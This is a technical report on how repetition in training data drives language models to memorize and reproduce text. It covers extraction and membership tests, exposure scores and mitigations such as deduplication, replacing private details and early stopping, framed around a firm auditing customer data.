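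C4's creators removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times, probably because the text around it varied. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one group contained 250,933 pages. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated and identical except for details such as places, businesses, products and dates. Repetition therefore comes more from page templates in C4 than in RealNews, where more of it comes from shared articles.

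### Who copies whom

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) give more recent figures in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They took a random sample of 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019, and used MinHash to find that 18.9% had at least one near-copy at another outlet.

The true share is probably higher, because the sample holds only about 28% of the full collection. If an article has a single reprint, there is a 28% chance that the reprint is also in the sample. With $k$ reprints, the chance that at least one is there is

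$$1-0.72^k$$

which is 63% for three reprints and 96% for ten. A sample therefore misses many lightly copied articles and underestimates the number of copies of the rest. A firm that wants copy counts should search all its files.

Metales and colleagues also labelled 150 of the matched pairs by type of copying, with help from an AI assistant. Agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between papers with the same owner for 40, syndication for 22, press releases for 8 and an aggregator for 1. The other 27 pairs were not copies of the same article but matched because of boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. When they deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles and compared the pairs again, the share of correct matches rose from 82% to 97%, but seven genuine copies no longer matched. It therefore makes sense to remove boilerplate before counting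 reprints, and to count it separately.

Of the 12,243 groups of copies in the sample, 7,550 involved two outlets and only 165 involved more than ten. If news behaves like the planted passages in earlier sections, a model trained for one epoch would be most likely to reproduce articles from those large groups.

The search found 92% of the reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers do, but none of the articles that three language models had paraphrased. Missing the paraphrases matters less for verbatim extraction, because they share few word sequences with the originals.

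### Do models reproduce reprinted news more often?

There is some indirect evidence that language models memorize news text repeated in their training data. Lee and colleagues examined 25,000 published outputs from Grover, a family of models trained on RealNews, and found that about 1.4% of the tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. They also measured one Grover model's perplexity on articles held back from training. It averaged 7.68 for articles with a near-duplicate in the training data and 9.45 for the others, so the model predicted the reprinted articles better. But reprinted articles may be easier to predict anyway, because agency reports follow standard forms.

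Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei to write the headline of the article a reader opened next. Headlines that occurred more often in the sessions matched the model's output more closely, with a correlation of 0.30 for exact matching from the first character and 0.33 for overall similarity. These correlations are moderate, and frequency explains only about a tenth of the variation. In the most extreme example, the model gave the same slightly garbled version of a popular headline for 25,840 of 193,815 prompts.

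Here, however, a headline's copy count is the number of times readers opened the article, so it measures popularity. Reprints raise the same problem, because editors reprint important stories, and other outlets then quote them and write about the same events in similar words. None of these studies separates the effect of reprinting from the effect of fame.

Assigning copy counts at random, as in the planted-passage experiments, would separate the effect of copying from that of fame. When the Hubble researchers did this with books, fame made little difference. Copying may therefore explain most of the effect in news too, but none of these studies tested that.

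### Financial news, biomedical text and arXiv abstracts

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, fixed the number of copies in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 150 documents from each of three domains, with eight copies of each document. Six epochs made 48 presentations. They then gave the model 50 tokens from each document and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 exactly. Before they applied any mitigation, the rates were:

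| Documents | Reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Financial news articles | 93.3% |
| Biomedical contexts | 91.3% |
| arXiv abstracts on machine learning | 91.9% |

With 150 documents in each group, the standard error is about two percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The test was also too easy to reveal differences between domains. In a separate experiment with the same model and number of epochs, the researchers planted made-up customer records and extracted none of them in full after one copy, 77% after three and 100% after eight. Extraction from this model is evidently near its maximum at eight copies. The researchers tested the news articles only at eight copies, so the 93.3% rate does not show how many copies it takes to make a news article extractable.

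The biomedical texts and abstracts were already public, so Qwen may have known some of them before fine-tuning. The experiment's control documents cannot be used to check this, because they were probably in the fine-tuning data too. The fine-tuned model's perplexity on them was between 1.09 and 1.46, which is far too low for ordinary prose that a model has never seen.

Repeated training on news articles led to very little verbatim memorization in an experiment at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, Ishihara and Takahashi (2024) trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on the newspaper's articles. They prompted it with the free opening of 1,000 articles and compared its greedy output with the first sentence behind the paywall. After 60 epochs, the output matched that sentence for less than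 one character on average before diverging. The longest match was 48 characters, compared with 12 for a general Japanese model of the same size, so the newspaper model had memorized a little.

Qwen is about 60 times larger than the Nikkei model and had already been trained on a vast amount of text. It was fine-tuned on only a few hundred documents, whereas the Nikkei model was trained on 1 to 2 billion tokens. Qwen's larger size and smaller fine-tuning set should both increase memorization, as the earlier results on model size and relative frequency suggest. A publisher that fine-tunes a large model on a small set of articles should expect a result closer to Qwen's.

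### Licences, page templates and form letters

Boilerplate varies in how exactly it repeats. A software licence usually has the same wording everywhere, and a website prints the same menu and copyright notice on every page. Copies of a disclaimer may differ in the company name or date, and form letters have fixed wording with gaps for details.

Suppose a firm's fine-tuning data contains 3,000 copies of a letter apologising for a late parcel, with gaps for the customer's name, the order number and a delivery date. The fixed wording appears 3,000 times, but each order number appears only once. The model will almost always reproduce a 50-token target that falls between two gaps, but it will almost never reproduce one that includes an order number, unless the number is already in the prompt. If the firm picks its targets at random, the extraction rate will depend largely on how far apart the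 gaps are.

Form letters also make good prompts because every customer who received the apology knows the wording before each filled-in detail. If 400 of the letters gave the same depot manager's direct phone number, any of those customers could prompt the model with the sentence that introduces the number.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted memorized text into three kinds. They studied Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, and counted a passage as memorized if a model reproduced 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt.

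- Recitation is the reproduction of text with more than five duplicates in the corpus. Examples include a Bible verse with 175 copies and a court's standard wording on summary judgment with 86.
- Reconstruction is the completion of a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a list of consecutive numbers. A model may be able to complete such text without having seen it.
- Recollection covers everything else, which means text with few copies and no such pattern.

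They set the threshold at six duplicates because the difference in perplexity between memorized and other text was greatest there. Thresholds of more than one and more than ten did not generally work better. The number of memorized passages grew with model size, but at different rates for each kind:

| | 70-million-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 4.3 times |
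| Reconstruction | 30,430 (7.4%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 (4.5%) | 249,733 (13.3%) | 13.5 times |

(The percentages for the larger model come from the counts, since the printed ones do not match them.)

Highly duplicated text therefore made up more than four fifths of what these models memorized. The table leaves out the passages they failed to reproduce, so it doesn't show what share of all highly duplicated text they memorized. Recollection grew faster, which suggests that results from small models can understate the risk to rare text in large ones.

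Some of the recollected text was not very rare. Examples include Bible passages and legal texts with two to five exact copies. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized slightly different versions of common wording. An exact search counts each version separately.

They also found that, once a passage had more than five duplicates, further copies hardly affected whether a model memorized it. This seems to conflict with the planted-passage experiments, where extraction often rose most steeply after ten copies or more. The method may explain part of the difference. Their statistical model appears to use the raw number of duplicates, which can run into the thousands, so it could easily miss a rise between 6 and 50 copies.

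Prashanth and colleagues suggest that people concerned about privacy may want to focus on recollection. This would be a mistake for the firm, because a signature that appears 40 times and contains an agent's mobile number counts as recitation, like the legal footer, even though the number is private.

### Counterfactual memorization

Another way to set common text aside is to measure how much one particular document contributes. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained many models on random subsets $S$ of the same data. For each document $x$, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

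$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}[M(f_S,x)\mid x\in S]-\mathbb{E}[M(f_S,x)\mid x\notin S]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. A score of 0.28 means that training on the document raised this share by 28 percentage points. The score does not show whether the model would reproduce the document on its own.

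For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models for 60 epochs, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. In RealNews, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two notices about new stock options, nearly identical except for the company, dates and prices, each scored about 0.036. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

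A much-repeated text can score low because the models that miss one copy usually train on others. Suppose a model predicts 95% of a notice's tokens correctly if it has trained on at least one copy, and 45% if it has trained on none. To keep the example simple, suppose also that further copies make no difference. If the data contains $c$ copies and each is in a given subset with a probability of one quarter, a model that misses one particular copy also misses the other $c-1$ with probability $0.75^{c-1}$. The score for that copy is therefore

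$$\text{mem}(x)=(0.95-0.45)\times0.75^{\,c-1}$$

| Copies in the full data | Chance of missing all the other copies | Score of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.002 |

A model trained on all the data would probably reproduce the notice with 20 copies more readily than the one with a single copy, but the single-copy notice has the higher score. This is because extraction depends on everything the model has learned about a text, while the score measures what one document adds.

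In the same experiment, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured how training on one news site's version of an AP report about Pope Benedict XVI affected predictions of a nearly identical version on another site. Training raised accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on the version in the training data and by 12.1 points on the other. Removing only the first site's article would leave much of the wording in the training data.

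A low score therefore doesn't prove that a text is safe. The agent's mobile number appears in 40 emails, and each email would add almost nothing to what the model learns from the other 39. All 40 could score close to zero even if a stranger could extract the number. To measure the number's total effect, the firm has to leave out every copy at once, as in the earlier comparison with and without the footer.

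### Reporting results by content type

Boilerplate can dominate an extraction rate simply because there is so much of it. Suppose the firm tests 1,000 passages on two versions of its model:

| Content | Copies | Passages tested | Extracted from model A | Extracted from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and legal footers | 1,000 or more | 600 | 594 | 480 |
| Form letters | 100–999 | 200 | 150 | 130 |
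| Signatures with phone numbers | 10–99 | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| Customers' own details | 1–9 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 680 (68%) |

Model B has the lower overall rate, but it reveals ten times as many phone numbers from signatures and is the only one to reveal customers' details. Model A's higher total comes mostly from legal text that the firm sends to everyone.

Published memorization rates can count harmless text along with private information. Lee and colleagues did not separate phone numbers from common phrases or famous quotations in their results, and they noted that much of the memorized text they found was fairly harmless. Most of the examples of memorized output in their appendix came from advertisements. A high rate in such a study is good evidence that the model copies repeated text, but it is a poor measure of how often the model reveals private information.

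The firm should also group each kind of content by copy count. The 60 signatures that came out of model B might all belong to long-serving agents whose signatures had 80 or 90 copies, or they might include those of new staff with only 12. The overall rate for signatures would be the same in both cases, but in the second the firm would have to worry about many more people.

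## Probing for a trace when the text does not come out

Even if the firm prompts its model a thousand times for the refund customer's number and never gets it, the model may still assign that number a higher probability than other numbers. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can check this. Such a trace can be good evidence that the number was in the training data, but it is much weaker evidence that a stranger could get the number from the model.

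### Loss gap and membership AUC

The simplest measure is the loss gap. Noor and colleagues define it as the average loss on comparable passages the model never saw, $R$, minus the average loss on passages it was trained on, $M$:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z\in R}L(z)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{z\in M}L(z)$$

A positive gap means the model predicts the trained passages better. If $L$ is the loss per token, then at a gap of 0.4 the trained tokens are about 1.5 times as probable on average, since $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$. The same gap could come from a small gain on every passage or a large gain on a few.

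Membership AUC, introduced earlier, is the chance that a trained passage ranks above an unseen one, for instance because its loss is lower. It can also hide a small group at high risk. If the firm's model has memorized 10% of its customers' numbers so well that they beat every control, and the other 90% look just like the controls, the AUC is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$$

which most people would read as close to chance.

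### The exposure score

The exposure score measures one passage at a time. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *The Secret Sharer*. The tester lists the planted secret together with other values that could equally well have been planted, and ranks them all by the probability the model gives them:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

The firm could rank the refund customer's number against 1,000 made-up numbers with the same area code, all placed after the same prefix. With 1,001 candidates, the score works out as follows:

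| Rank of the real number | Exposure | Share of candidates ranked at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 − 0 = 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.97 − 6.64 = 3.32 | 10% |
| 501 | 9.97 − 8.97 = 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,001 | 9.97 − 9.97 = 0 | 100% |

Each extra point of exposure halves the share in the last column. That share is also the p-value from the conformal test described earlier, so exposure measures the same evidence on a logarithmic scale.

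The number of candidates sets the maximum score, which is 9.97 here. A number that barely beats the other 1,000 therefore gets the same score as one that the model gives a probability of 99%. Even if the real number ranks first, many untested numbers could rank above it. If seven digits follow the area code, there are ten million possible numbers, and the rule of three allows up to 0.3% of them, or 30,000, to rank higher. More candidates raise the maximum, which was 13.29 for the 10,000 possible codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the candidates' losses and extrapolated it, which removes the maximum but requires the curve to be accurate at its far end.

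The exposure score is usually above zero even without any memorization. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) reports that random ordering gives a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44. When Noor and colleagues added noise to the training of LLaMA-3.2-1B to protect privacy, the mean exposure was 1.47, which is about what chance would produce.

### Exposure is not a copy count

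The same number of repetitions can produce very different exposure scores, so a score can't be used to infer how many times a model was trained on a passage. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases up to 10,000 times in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, and exposure reached only 10. In contrast, a small translation model they trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a planted number after four insertions.

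The timing of the copies also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with eight copies of each secret code. With a constant learning rate, the median exposure was 3.7 when all eight copies came in the first fifth of training and 13.29, the maximum possible, when they came in the last fifth. With a learning rate that fell during training, the median was 8.8 for early copies and 1.3 for late ones. Late copies therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, when the last training steps are very small.

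A high rank doesn't guarantee that the model will output the text. In one of Carlini and colleagues' models, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among all billion possibilities. The number began with 2, but the most probable digit after the words "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed it. In Smart Compose, even an exposure of 10 was far too low for the researchers' search to find the planted phrases. If three words were unknown and the vocabulary had 20,000 words, a search would have to guess about 43 bits. An exposure of 10 would remove ten of them, which would still leave billions of candidates.

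The size of the candidate set also explains an odd result in their Enron experiment. They recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but failed to recover a card number with 36. Nine digits have a maximum exposure of about 30 and sixteen digits about 53, so the social security number was at its limit and the card number was well short of it. (Extrapolated estimates can overshoot the maximum.)

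### Loss and repetition in pretraining

For ordinary text in a base model's training data, even hundreds of copies may leave little trace in the loss. Nik Khah tested this in September 2026 on 162 sentences from six classic novels, using exact copy counts from infini-gram. Most of the controls were the same kind of sentence with one word replaced by a near-synonym, and infini-gram found no copies of any of them. For OLMo-2 1B, the loss gave these AUCs:

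| Sentences | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–9 copies | 0.66 |
| 10–99 copies | 0.59 |
| 100–999 copies | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median of about 1,200 copies | 0.83 |

The first three values are the same within sampling error, and the least repeated sentences happen to have the highest. The value for famous lines is based on only twelve lines and ten controls, and its 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.98.

These AUCs compare different sentences, some of which are easier to predict than others. Nik Khah therefore also ran the same sentences through two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose training corpora contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. If OLMo-2's corpus has more copies of a sentence, OLMo-2 should have a relatively lower loss on it. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's mostly cancels out the sentence's difficulty, which affects both models.

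OLMo-2 might simply be better at, say, Melville's prose. Across the six novels, the correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.94 for models of about 7 billion parameters, but six data points cannot separate memorization from a better fit with an author's style. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same novel. Over 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair and −0.07 for models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation. The first correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and the second could be due to chance.

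### What a one-word edit measures

Nik Khah paired each sentence with a control that changed one word and kept almost everything else the same. In more than 90% of pairs, the original had a lower loss than the control, typically by about 0.4 per token. This gap should be wider for sentences with more copies if memorization caused it, but it did not clearly increase between 1 and 999 copies.

The gap mostly reflects the author's choice of words. Austen wrote "quite a week", and "rather a week" is worse English, so a good language model gives the original a higher probability whether or not it has seen the sentence. A test that compared each sentence with its own edit would be right more than 90% of the time and could easily be mistaken for a strong membership test. Replacing the edits with newly written modern sentences raised the AUC for the famous lines from 0.83 to 0.94, although the lines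 stayed the same.

Random digits avoid this problem. Nobody chose the last digits of the refund customer's phone number because they sounded right, so made-up numbers are a fair comparison. The refund agent's sentences have no such natural substitutes, so the exposure score is much easier to interpret for a phone number than for prose.

### Fame and copy count at the top

Nik Khah's data cannot show whether the famous lines' higher AUC comes from their copies or from their fame, because both corpora contain many copies of these lines. The ratio of the counts in the two corpora varied about sixfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles for famous lines, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences. To separate the effects, Nik Khah would have needed lines with thousands of copies in one corpus and few in the other.

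One result does point towards memorization, though it comes from only twelve famous lines, too few to settle the question. The gap between the original and edited lines grew from 0.55 per token in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to 0.93 in the 13-billion-parameter one, a larger increase than for ordinary sentences. Memorization could explain this growth, since larger models tend to memorize more, while the lines are equally famous for both models.

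Assigning copy counts at random removes the problem. Using this method, Wei and colleagues found an AUC close to 1 for Hubble's book passages after 64 copies. This effect is much stronger than the one Nik Khah found, but the model was larger and the passages were much longer than single sentences, so chance variation between tokens averages out more. Nik Khah's flat result therefore shows that loss is a poor guide to natural repetition of single sentences, but it doesn't rule out that a few dozen copies can leave a trace.

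### Why fine-tuning leaves a clearer trace

In fine-tuning, one copy can be enough. When Noor and colleagues chose the training settings for each model by its performance on the tasks, a membership test reached an AUC above 0.96 for three of the four models. For VaultGemma-1B it was 0.984. At least a quarter of the planted records had only one copy, so even if all the test's errors fell on them, their AUC would be at least

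$$\frac{0.984-0.75}{0.25}\approx0.94$$

Yet the model reproduced only 4% of these records.

Fine-tuned text is easier to detect for the same reasons it is easier to extract, because each passage is a far larger share of the data and the model has little time to forget it. Training for several epochs adds to the effect. Hayes and colleagues' work on strong membership attacks, also titled *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), compared one epoch over a dataset with two epochs over half of it. AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with the second epoch, although the total amount of training was the same. They also found that AUC stayed below 0.7 in typical single-epoch pretraining, and that whether an individual text was judged to be in the training data could change with the random seed.

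A firm that fine-tunes a model also has the base model, which an outsider examining pretraining usually lacks. The firm can subtract the base model's loss on a passage from the fine-tuned model's loss, which removes much of the effect of the passage's ordinary difficulty. Jagielski recommends this kind of calibration because it can make exposure a much more sensitive measure.

Still, training does not always leave a clear trace. Noor and colleagues used the same settings for all four models and measured AUCs between 0.51 and 0.74. A secret can also leave almost no trace after many copies if the model can copy it from the prompt during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to write codes that also appeared in its input, then hid the codes and measured exposure. After 64 copies, exposure was still below 1.2, which is close to chance. When the input had never contained the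 codes, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies.

This changes how the firm would count numbers quoted in replies. If a customer's email contains his number and the agent's reply quotes it, training rewards the model for writing the number, which it can do most easily by copying it from the email. Thirty such replies probably teach the model much less about his number than thirty replies that quote it when the email omits it.

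### Predicting which passages come out

Noor and colleagues' results, mentioned earlier, suggest that measuring the loss on every passage and flagging only those with the lowest loss is a poor substitute for extraction tests. The researchers used AUC to measure how well a score separated the training records that the model reproduced from those it did not.

Over 19,200 tests, of which 3,613 ended in extraction, loss scored 0.691, exposure 0.689 and a window-based membership test, which looks for local signs of memorization within a text, 0.544. These pooled results include runs in which the researchers limited each example's influence on training. In the ordinary runs alone, the scores varied considerably between models:

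| Model | Loss | Window-based test | Copy count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Exposure is not in the table because its scores are the same as those for loss. Exposure ranks each record's loss against the losses of the same unseen records, so within one model the two measures put the records in the same order.

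The last column, which Noor and colleagues did not calculate, is derived from the extraction rates at each copy count. It shows that the number of times each record appeared would have predicted extraction far better than either score. The comparison favours copy count somewhat, because the researchers knew the counts exactly and spread them from 1 to 50. A firm's own counts would be less accurate, and copy count cannot distinguish between two passages with the same number of copies. Even so, copy count is a better starting point than loss for deciding which passages to test.

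One likely reason for the weak result is that loss depends both on how easy a passage was to predict to begin with and on how much training changed that. A predictable email can have a low loss even if the model has not learned the phone number in it.

### Leaks behind a low average

An audit that reports only a membership AUC can miss serious leaks. With ordinary training at the common settings, Gemma-3-1B's AUC was 0.514, barely above chance, although the model reproduced 62% of the records with 50 copies.

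*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia 6.9B. The paper first shows that membership benchmarks can be misleading. On one popular benchmark, a classifier that used only the words in each text, with no language model, reached an AUC of 0.97 because the training texts and unseen texts came from different periods. On a fairer benchmark, which split a single corpus at random, a similar classifier scored 0.65, and sampling text from Pythia models did not significantly improve on that.

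Maricato then tried extraction on 500 documents from Pythia's training data that contained an email address or phone number. For each document, the model received the text just before the address or number and produced 32 random continuations of it. For 83 documents (16.6%), at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it when given the opening of an unrelated document. The rate was 21% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers, and about three times higher in code and configuration files than in prose.

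The control with an unrelated opening rules out addresses that the model writes in any context, but not those it could work out from a name in the correct opening, so some of the 83 may be guesses. Either way, an attacker would have had the address, and no one could have predicted this from an AUC close to chance.

### Traces that give little away

A model can show a clear trace of a secret without leaking it. As an example, Che trained Pythia-410M to narrow each of a secret's four tokens to four equally likely options. A probability of one in four is very high for a random token, and a loss test perfectly distinguished the secret from unseen text. But four options for each of four tokens leave 256 possible secrets. Greedy decoding failed to produce the secret, and a list of 16 guesses contained it in only one of 16 trials.

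Whether this secret is safe depends on the attacker. Someone who could check a few hundred guesses, for instance by calling phone numbers, would find it. The loss test alone cannot show whether the secret is safe, because it does not measure how many guesses an attacker would still have to check.

Extracting a secret is weaker evidence of training when the secret is predictable. In another of Che's experiments, guesses based only on the preceding text reproduced 32% of the more predictable planted secrets, so seeing one in the output would have proved little about training. Membership tests separated trained from unseen secrets almost perfectly, whether or not the secrets were predictable.

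### Choosing between a loss probe and an extraction test

A loss probe is useful for comparing training settings before a model reproduces any planted text. If two versions of the firm's model both reproduce none of 300 planted numbers, the extraction test cannot distinguish them. If the median exposure is 1 in the first and 6 in the second, the second has retained much more, and the firm can expect it to start leaking at a lower copy count. In the Hubble results, loss also revealed memorization at lower copy counts than exact extraction did.

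Probing is also the right tool for showing that someone trained on a text, provided that the controls are fair. Suppose a publisher adds a random ten-digit number to each of its articles before releasing them. If a developer trains a model on the articles, the publisher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to those numbers with the probabilities it assigns to others that were generated in the same way but never released. Without training, a released number would have only about a one in a thousand chance of ranking first among 1,001. The publisher should use many articles, since one result this strong would often turn up by chance in a thousand tests. It also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

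Ordinary sentences are much weaker evidence, because the publisher has no fair substitutes for the words its writers chose, and near-copies on other sites can cause the false positives described earlier.

The firm has to try to extract its customers' numbers from the model before telling them that strangers cannot. It has reason to try more prompts on numbers with high exposure scores, but it should test the low-scoring ones too. Che's hidden trigger, the prompt that recovered a text from a model that had passed the usual audits, worked best on short secrets. It recovered nearly all secrets of one or two tokens, while the best ordinary membership test found between 8% and 23% of them at a 5% false-positive rate.

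## Reducing extraction of repeated text

If an audit shows that the firm's model outputs the refund customer's number, the firm can change its training files, its training method or both. Changes to the files are cheaper and easier to check, so most firms should start with them.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication deletes all but one copy of repeated text before training. Tools find the copies by searching for exact matches of 50-token passages or by comparing whole documents, as described earlier.

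Lee and colleagues measured the effect of both methods in 2021. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 web pages and one on each deduplicated version, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. These are the shares of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data:

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
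|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The deduplicated models produced roughly a tenth as much memorized text as the original model and generally predicted new text as well. Their smaller datasets also made training cheaper. But these results come from pretraining and from text generated without a prompt, so the firm should not expect the same improvement when someone prompts its fine-tuned model with the start of an email.

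The deduplicated models still copied more often when prompted with the opening of a page that had duplicates in C4 than with the opening of a unique page. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same three models, suspect that the deduplication tools missed some duplicates, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect.

For example, if the firm's apology for late parcels has a gap for a name, date or order number every 40 tokens, an exact search for repeated 50-token stretches finds none and leaves all 3,000 copies in place. Comparing whole documents would find the repeated letters, but not the same apology pasted into 3,000 otherwise original emails.

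Deleting text by its position works better for email. The firm can remove everything below the line that introduces a quoted message, then the signature and footer. In the exercise-bike thread, deleting quoted text reduces the number of copies of the paragraph about the customer's heart operation from six to one. It reduces the number of copies of the agent's signature only from 40 to 28, because the remaining 28 are at the end of his own emails. The firm therefore has to delete signatures separately.

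Capping is a milder option that keeps a few copies of each passage. It suits wording that the model should learn, such as the standard explanation of the returns policy. Even a low cap can be too high for private details. In the planted-detail experiment, two copies were enough for Gemma-2-2B to reproduce 9% of the addresses and numbers.

Sometimes the firm wants to keep repeated text, such as a disclaimer that a regulator may require word for word in every email. Deduplication could remove copies the model needs to learn it. Lee and colleagues warn that it could also delete repeated attributions, so that a model learns the content without its source. If the model has to write the disclaimer itself, the firm should keep enough copies for it to do so reliably and check that they contain no private details. It is safer to have the drafting tool add the disclaimer after the model has finished,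 because the wording will always be right and the training files do not need to contain it.

### Replacing private details

None of this removes the refund customer's number, because he typed it into 40 different messages. The firm has to search for the number and replace it in each one.

Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tested this approach on 10,000 Enron emails. The emails contained 24,480 different addresses, and the most common one appeared 879 times. Their method keeps the first occurrence of each address and replaces every later one with an invented address in the same format. The invented address keeps one part of the original, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. For comparison, they tried a form of deduplication that deleted email headers containing repeated addresses but kept the rest of the text.

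They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL for three epochs on each version and tested it at 30 points during training. Each test used 16,000 prompts from ordinary web pages and counted how many of the dataset's addresses appeared in the output. The averages were:

| Training data | Addresses extracted | Perplexity on unseen Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeated addresses replaced | 0.049% | 6.80 |
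| Headers with repeated addresses deleted | 0.084% | 7.96 |

Joshi and Smith report that replacement reduced extraction by 81% and deduplication by 69%. (The averages in the table give slightly larger reductions, 84% and 73%.) Perplexity rose by about 6% with replacement and 24% with deduplication.

The perplexity comparison is probably biased towards replacement. The test emails apparently still had their headers, and a model trained on few headers will predict them badly, even if it predicts the rest of an email well. On Wikipedia text and web pages, the deduplicated model had the lower perplexity.

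The extraction rates are low partly because the prompts had nothing to do with Enron. Prompting the model with the words just before an address would probably extract more, and the experiment does not show how well replacement works against such prompts.

Joshi and Smith left the first occurrence of each address in the data so that the model could still use it in later tasks. Over three epochs, the model still sees that address three times. The firm does not need to take this risk, because its drafting tool can look up a customer's number in the customer database. The firm should replace all 40 occurrences with different made-up numbers, since a single replacement would also be repeated. The replacements should not keep any of the original digits, which would make the original number easier to guess.

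Replacement only removes the details that a search finds. A search that recognises the refund customer's number only when it is written with spaces would leave 15 of the 40 copies in the data. Names and health details are harder to find because they have no fixed format. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) cite a test of three standard tools on medical records in which none removed every identifying detail.

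### Training for fewer epochs

Shorter training reduces the number of times the model is trained on each passage, including passages that the firm's searches missed. Many developers decide when to stop by measuring how well the model predicts text held back from training or performs the task. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that stopping based on these measures is often too late to prevent memorization.

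Researchers fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 20. Memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the model did best on either performance measure.

Slack and Al Moubayed tried a rule for stopping fine-tuning based on partial copying. They measured what percentage of the four-, five- and six-token runs in the targets also appeared, in any order, in the model's output. In the epoch before the model memorized a passage, that passage usually scored higher than passages the model never memorized. Stopping when the average score passed 20% gave good results.

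They also tried adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\sum_{g}\left[\max\{0,\;p_\theta(g)-p_{\theta_0}(g)-\tau\}\right]^2$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $g$ is a short run of tokens. The model in training gives that run the probability $p_\theta(g)$, and the base model gives it $p_{\theta_0}(g)$. The penalty applies only when the difference is larger than the margin $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If the margin is 0.1 and fine-tuning raises the probability of a stock phrase from 0.85 to 0.90, there is no penalty. If it raises the probability of a customer's number from almost zero to 0.90, the penalty is about $0.8^2\lambda = 0.64\lambda$.

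The next table averages their results for six models. It includes a published alternative called Goldfish loss, which leaves a random selection of tokens out of the loss:

| Method | Targets reproduced | Drop in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping rule | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Penalty on short runs of tokens | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The stopping rule more than halved memorization and needed no change to the training method. It lowered performance by 7.8%, which Slack and Al Moubayed call minimal but users might well notice. The penalty did better on both measures, but it required running the base model alongside the one in training.

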